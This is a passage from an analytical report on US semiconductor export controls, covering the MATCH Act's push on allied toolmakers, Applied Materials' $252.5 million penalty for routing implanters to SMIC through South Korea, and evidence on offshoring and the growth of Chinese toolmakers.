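| Servicing in restricted facilities | Licences denied | Licences denied | Licence required |

ChinaTalk's description of the House and Senate versions as identical in substance is roughly true of the bills as introduced, but the substitute gave allies three months longer to negotiate. Both House texts would have expired after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the controls as almost impossible to change once enacted.

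The substitute included a clause, which reads almost like an answer to Barbe and Hunt, stating that nothing in the act directed officials to impose unilateral controls that allied controls did not match in practice. But the same text required new restrictions on American tools by day 240 even if the allies refused. The two provisions are consistent only if the United States could make up for a refusal by imposing its own rules on Dutch and Japanese tools. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the substitute 36 to 8, according to BillTrack50.

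### Equal rules or imposed rules

The sponsors' argument is partly about fairness. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, endorses the bill in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), saying it would close the gap between American and allied controls. American toolmakers gave up sales and service contracts in China assuming that their rivals would soon have to do the same. ChinaTalk puts servicing in China at as much as 25 percent of some allied companies' income. The bill's supporters share Barbe and Hunt's worry that unilateral controls hurt American firms, but they would address it by threatening allies, which the brief did not propose.

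They also expect the ban on servicing to work quickly. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the affected machines would be unusable within a year. ChinaTalk was more doubtful, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and these engineers could go to work for the fabs. Replacement parts would be harder to find, especially for lithography machines. The bill also left it unclear whether independent suppliers could keep supplying lasers for ASML's machines, and ChinaTalk expected the administration to enforce only the minimum.

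The Dutch government objects to the bill in principle. It lobbied against the act in June 2026, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of European Union trade ministers on 30 November. Germany also has an industrial interest, since the ASML suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had no leakage. That does not answer the American complaint that Dutch rules allow servicing.

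ASML argues that a forced cut-off would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese tools, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes. The company has an interest in making this argument, since IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put its sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Multilateral controls reduce the danger of design-out but not this one, because a Chinese fab that cannot buy from any ally has even more reason to buy at home.

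Allies have resisted American export controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the comparison only partly fits, because the United States has negotiated over chipmaking tools for years and the allies' main stake is commercial. But the dispute still shows the risk in the bill's timetable. If Washington backed down after day 150, the new restrictions on American firms would already be in force, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell. If it did not, those competitors would have a strong reason to stop using American parts.

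### The bill's status in December 2026

Supporters tried to pass the MATCH Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Baumgartner proposed adding it to the House version in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). In July, a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks' office reported that Senate managers would include it in their package of amendments, together with two bills on AI chips (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026, *Tech*). China condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National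 Defense Authorization*).

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the three bills to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it. The negotiated version would give allies 150 days to align, and companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill, and the MATCH Act was not law.

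## What happened to production and to China's dependence

Barbe and Hunt expected that toolmakers would move production abroad to escape unilateral controls, and that over time both toolmakers and their customers would drop American technology. They could judge the first prediction only from what executives chose to say in public. In February 2026, BIS published extracts from Applied Materials' internal documents when it announced a penalty of $252.5 million.

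### Applied Materials' detour through South Korea

Applied built the core of its ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and normally shipped it straight to the customer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company's trade group began discussing another route in spring 2020. When SMIC ordered a machine, workers in Gloucester would start building it. Applied would then send the unfinished machine and the remaining parts to a site in South Korea that had mainly refurbished used implanters. Staff there would finish and test the machine and ship it to China.

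The company called this process "dual-build". It was preparing in case Washington classed SMIC as a military user and required licences. That spring, the company's chief executive publicly described the ability to build the same products in two places as protection against events such as COVID-19.

On 25 September 2020 BIS sent Applied an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling a particular company that it needs a licence. Applied had made its last unlicensed direct shipment from Gloucester to SMIC four days earlier. The day after the letter, a manager at the Gloucester subsidiary told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea. Applied enlarged the Korean site and a contractor's plant, and the first machine left in March 2021. By then SMIC was on the Entity List, and BIS had not yet decided on Applied's requests for licences to ship directly from Gloucester.

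The documents show that Applied did not wait because it stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. In January 2021 a manager warned that SMIC had several competitors "knocking on their door" with offers of immediate delivery. Applied did not expect to win back any business it lost. Delay alone worried both buyer and seller, as Khan had warned.

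BIS charged Applied with making 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and attempting two more, worth about $126 million altogether. Applied was therefore still sending these machines through South Korea when Barbe and Hunt wrote that no toolmaker had publicly blamed trade restrictions for its foreign production.

Applied admitted the conduct. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, which is the most the law allows, and was the second-highest in BIS history, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Applied must also audit its export compliance twice, and BIS can bar it from exporting for three years if it fails to pay or complete the audits. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million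 Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026).

### Why the implanters were still American

Applied's staff first asked whether the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the machine. If it did, they treated the machine as foreign-made. They then applied the *de minimis* rule, under which American parts that need no licence of their own don't count, and concluded that the machine contained too little controlled U.S. content to need a licence.

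Substantial transformation is a customs-law test of where a product comes from, used for purposes such as tariffs. A product passes if it leaves the factory with a new name, character or use. Applied had its own checklist, which relied heavily on the hours of labour in South Korea. When a machine passed, staff manually overrode the company's software block on shipments to SMIC.

BIS replied that this test appears nowhere in the export rules and that labour does not affect whether the rules cover an item. Production had begun in Massachusetts to fill an order from SMIC, and nearly all the remaining parts, including the foreign-made ones, had also come from Gloucester. In the bureau's view, the Korean staff had finished an American machine rather than created a foreign one. The machine therefore needed a licence as an item of U.S. origin, and the *de minimis* rule, which covers only foreign-made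 items, did not apply.

Each implanter also needed an outer enclosure and a "factory interface", which provides automation and safety features. These were made in Asia and went from Singapore to SMIC without entering the United States. Workers then joined them to the rest of the machine at the Chinese fab. BIS accepted that neither the *de minimis* rule nor the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covered them, so U.S. rules applied only to the part of the machine that came from Massachusetts.

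The case leaves much unsettled between those two situations. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials* points out that BIS did not specify how much foreign content would make a machine foreign-made. It is also unclear whether the result would have changed if the foreign parts had gone directly to South Korea instead of through Gloucester. The export rules define neither "U.S. origin" nor "foreign made", and Fenwick notes that much of the industry had been using the test that BIS rejected.

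A toolmaker could try to avoid this ruling by moving more of its production and purchasing abroad, which is what Barbe and Hunt feared. This has since become less effective for sales to SMIC, because BIS's later version of the FDPR also covers some foreign-made tools.

Lawyers disagree about whether Applied set out to break the rules. Arnold & Porter says the evidence shows "active evasion", while ArentFox Schiff says BIS did not accuse the company of trying to evade the controls. The order attributes the violations to a misunderstanding. Applied's intent hardly matters for the brief's prediction, because the company moved the work in response to a control that it first expected and then faced.

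Applied moved only a small amount of work. It set up the Korean process for one customer and kept supplying all the others from Gloucester, where it expanded capacity during the same period. The shipments at issue were worth about half a percent of the company's revenue in fiscal 2022 alone. They still depended on a factory in Massachusetts, so they are weak evidence that a company would build complete machines abroad to avoid a control. They do show that a company can quickly move the last stages of production. Applied adapted an existing plant in only six months, while a new one takes years.

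### How much of China's equipment comes from U.S. firms' foreign plants

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, looked for the same effect across the industry. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written in late 2024, he compared an estimate of what Applied, Lam and KLA earned from selling chipmaking tools in China, excluding services and other products, with the value of U.S. exports of chipmaking machinery to China, according to American trade data. If the firms shipped everything from the United States, the two figures would be about equal.

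| Year | Firms' sales in China per $1 of U.S. exports to China | Implied share of sales not exported directly from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.10 | 9% |
| 2020 | $1.50 | 33% |
| 2021 | $1.60 | 38% |
| 2024 | $3.10 | 68% |

The last column is a simple calculation that assumes the three firms made all the exports. Foreign companies with American factories made some of them, so the true shares could be higher.

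Allen concludes that the controls "likely caused" much of this shift. The timing fits, and industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift originally came from firms legally avoiding controls that applied only to shipments from American soil. The shift is much larger than Barbe and Hunt could see in their trade data, which stopped in 2020.

However, the ratio measures where goods were shipped from, not where they were made. If American trade statistics counted Applied's unfinished implanters as exports to South Korea, they would look like offshore production even though they came largely from Massachusetts. Commercial decisions, such as Lam's move to Malaysia, also explain part of the rise. It is impossible to tell from the data which machines Lam would have built there without the controls.

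The brief did not anticipate that Chinese buyers would also press toolmakers to move production out of the United States. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese customers were requiring American and other foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and to remove U.S. citizens from their supply chains. A toolmaker that would otherwise keep production in Texas might have to move it to keep a customer. These demands make sense given the 2022 restrictions on U.S. persons, but they could also eliminate American jobs tied to sales that need no licence.

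Allen finished this work around December 2024, when the extended foreign direct product rule (FDPR) removed much of the legal advantage of building in Singapore or Malaysia. If companies had built there mainly to avoid export controls, investment should have slowed since then.

Applied has kept investing in Singapore. In August 2026 it announced that it had expanded manufacturing and research there with a new $500 million campus, which it linked to demand for AI infrastructure (Applied Materials (2026), *Third Quarter 2026 Results*). KLA had also committed to a major expansion in Singapore by the time of Allen's paper. Applied has commercial reasons to stay, including lower operating costs, nearby customers and reduced tax rates that begin to expire in fiscal 2030. Many of its tools also remain outside the strictest controls, so making them in Singapore may still offer some legal advantage.

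### What the American subsidies bought

According to Applied Materials' *Form 10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended October 26, 2025* (2025), the company makes its products mainly in the United States, Singapore, Taiwan and Israel and has 14.4 million square feet of space worldwide. Barbe and Hunt calculated that 40 percent of its floor space was overseas in 2020, but the company no longer gives the breakdown by country that they used.

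Applied Materials reports the value of its buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets by region. In fiscal 2025, the value of those in the United States rose from $3.8 billion to $5.1 billion, while the value of those elsewhere rose by only $70 million. These figures are better evidence that the company is investing heavily in America than that it has stopped investing abroad. The accounts put just $21 million of assets in all of Southeast Asia, which is hard to reconcile with Singapore being one of the company's main manufacturing sites.

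Some of that investment earned a tax credit like the one Barbe and Hunt had asked Congress to consider. The CHIPS Act created a 25 percent credit for certain investments in domestic chip manufacturing, which both toolmakers and chipmakers can claim. By October 2025 Applied had recorded reductions of $233 million to its current tax bill and $548 million to future ones. At the 25 percent rate, this corresponds to about $3.1 billion of investment. Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in July 2025, but construction must begin before 1 January 2027 to qualify.

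These sums do not show how much Applied would have invested without the credit. The company also warned that, under the 2025 tax law, some credits might not be worth claiming if it had to give up large deductions.

Barbe and Hunt had also hoped that subsidies for American fabs would draw toolmakers home by giving them more customers in the United States. So far, Applied's U.S. revenue has fallen, from $4.0 billion in fiscal 2023 to $3.1 billion in fiscal 2025, when its revenue was $6.9 billion in Taiwan and $5.6 billion in South Korea. Fabs take years to build and buy their tools in bursts, so American orders could still recover. But most of Applied's customers remain in Asia, and the commercial case for building tools near them is as strong as it was in 2022.

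### Chinese toolmakers' gains

The brief also made a prediction about design-out, in which toolmakers remove American parts from their machines. The available figures mostly show which toolmakers Chinese fabs buy from, so they provide little evidence about whether design-out is happening.

In CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) calculated Chinese companies' share of the world market for each kind of tool in 2025.

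| Kind of tool | Chinese firms' share of world sales, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Polishing (chemical mechanical planarization) | 12.6% |
| Etch and clean | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 9.8% |
| Lithography | 0.2% |

Their share of the deposition market rose by 2.4 percentage points in a single year, and their share of the ion implanter market by 2.8 points. These were two of the five largest gains by any country in any category of fabrication equipment. The gain in implanters reversed five years of decline.

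Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market understates the change inside China. Allen found that in 2023 they supplied 3.2 percent of the world's equipment but 9.6 percent of what customers in China bought, because China accounted for about a third of all purchases. If China still accounted for a third in 2025 and Chinese firms sold almost entirely at home, a 10 percent share of the world market would mean about 30 percent of the Chinese market. This rough estimate suggests that Chinese etch and deposition tools have become a normal choice for many Chinese fabs. Etch and deposition tools are also the main products of Lam and Applied. As of late 2024, Chinese equipment was still almost entirely for older generations of chip.

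In lithography, by contrast, the domestic share of 0.2 percent means that Chinese fabs still bought nearly all their machines abroad in 2025, though it does not rule out a working Chinese prototype. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap had called for domestic production of immersion DUV machines before 2025 and of EUV machines before 2030. Lithography is the chokepoint that has held best, and it is also the one that depends most on the Netherlands and Japan.

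### Did the controls cause the switch?

Two CSIS papers give opposing answers. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, argues that broad unilateral controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools. In its account, Chinese fabs no longer trust American suppliers, so they turn to domestic and third-country ones. American toolmakers then lose revenue that would have paid for research, and the United States eventually loses its technical lead. Much as Barbe and Hunt did, the paper recommends limiting new unilateral controls and offering allies incentives to join multilateral ones. Applied Materials and another U.S. toolmaker, Onto Innovation, funded the paper.

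Allen, whose paper had support from the RAND Corporation, replies that China had decided to replace foreign tools long before the controls. The 2015 roadmap set a target of 50 percent domestic equipment for 90–32nm chips before 2020, and a 2006 plan had already called for self-sufficiency. China also came to dominate the manufacture of solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States never controlled exports of that equipment. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, though growth has slowed somewhat since 2021.

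One of Allen's examples fits Reinsch and colleagues' argument about loss of trust better than his own. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology, and the work occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant U.S. control applied to YMTC at the time. But Washington had cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American chips the year before, and YMTC acted because it feared the same treatment. Controls on one company can thus lead others to replace American technology.

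Allen accepts that the controls made China more eager to replace American tools. The disagreement is over whether a lack of motivation had been holding Chinese toolmakers back. Before October 2022 they could legally buy American components and hire American experts to improve their machines, but the later controls made both much harder to get. If Chinese firms already had all the money and political support they could use, extra motivation would have helped them less than the loss of foreign parts hurt them. This is plausible, especially since Khan and his co-authors had found in 2021 that the young industry lacked components and engineers more than it lacked money. Allen acknowledges that the data cannot settle the question.

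Sales figures are limited evidence about design-out because Chinese fabs were stockpiling tools in case controls tightened. Through 2024, the big American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers all increased their Chinese revenue faster than their revenue elsewhere. But if a fab buys several years' worth of American machines before switching to Chinese ones, the switch won't show up in sales figures until the stockpile runs out.

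Applied's Chinese revenue then fell from $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024 to $8.5 billion in fiscal 2025, and from 37 to 30 percent of its total. The controls certainly contributed to the drop, and the end of stockpiling or a switch to other suppliers may have too. TrendForce reported that the company estimated restrictions had closed off about 10 percent of the Chinese market to it in fiscal 2024 and more than twice as much in fiscal 2025. Applied's chief executive said foreign competitors could still sell to customers that the company could not.

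Research spending has so far grown, contrary to what Reinsch and colleagues feared. Applied Materials increased its research and development spending from $3.2 billion to $3.6 billion in fiscal 2025, even as its Chinese sales fell. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, revenue was 53 percent higher than a year earlier because of demand for AI chips, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). The AI boom may be making up for lost Chinese sales that would hurt the company in an ordinary year.

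A better test would cover only the tools that American firms may still sell freely in China, and track which suppliers gain when those firms lose sales. If Chinese industrial policy is the main cause of the losses, Japanese and Dutch suppliers should be losing market share to Chinese ones about as fast as American firms are. They should be keeping their customers, or taking some from the Americans, if the main cause is distrust of the United States. The test would also need to cover several years after the stockpiling ended, and separate the fabs that BIS had placed on the Entity List from other fabs. CSET's market shares do not divide sales in this way. They also show Chinese firms losing market share in tools for assembling, testing and packaging chips, where U.S. controls are lighter. This would be expected if the controls were helping Chinese makers of other kinds of tools, but one year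 of data is too little to rely on.
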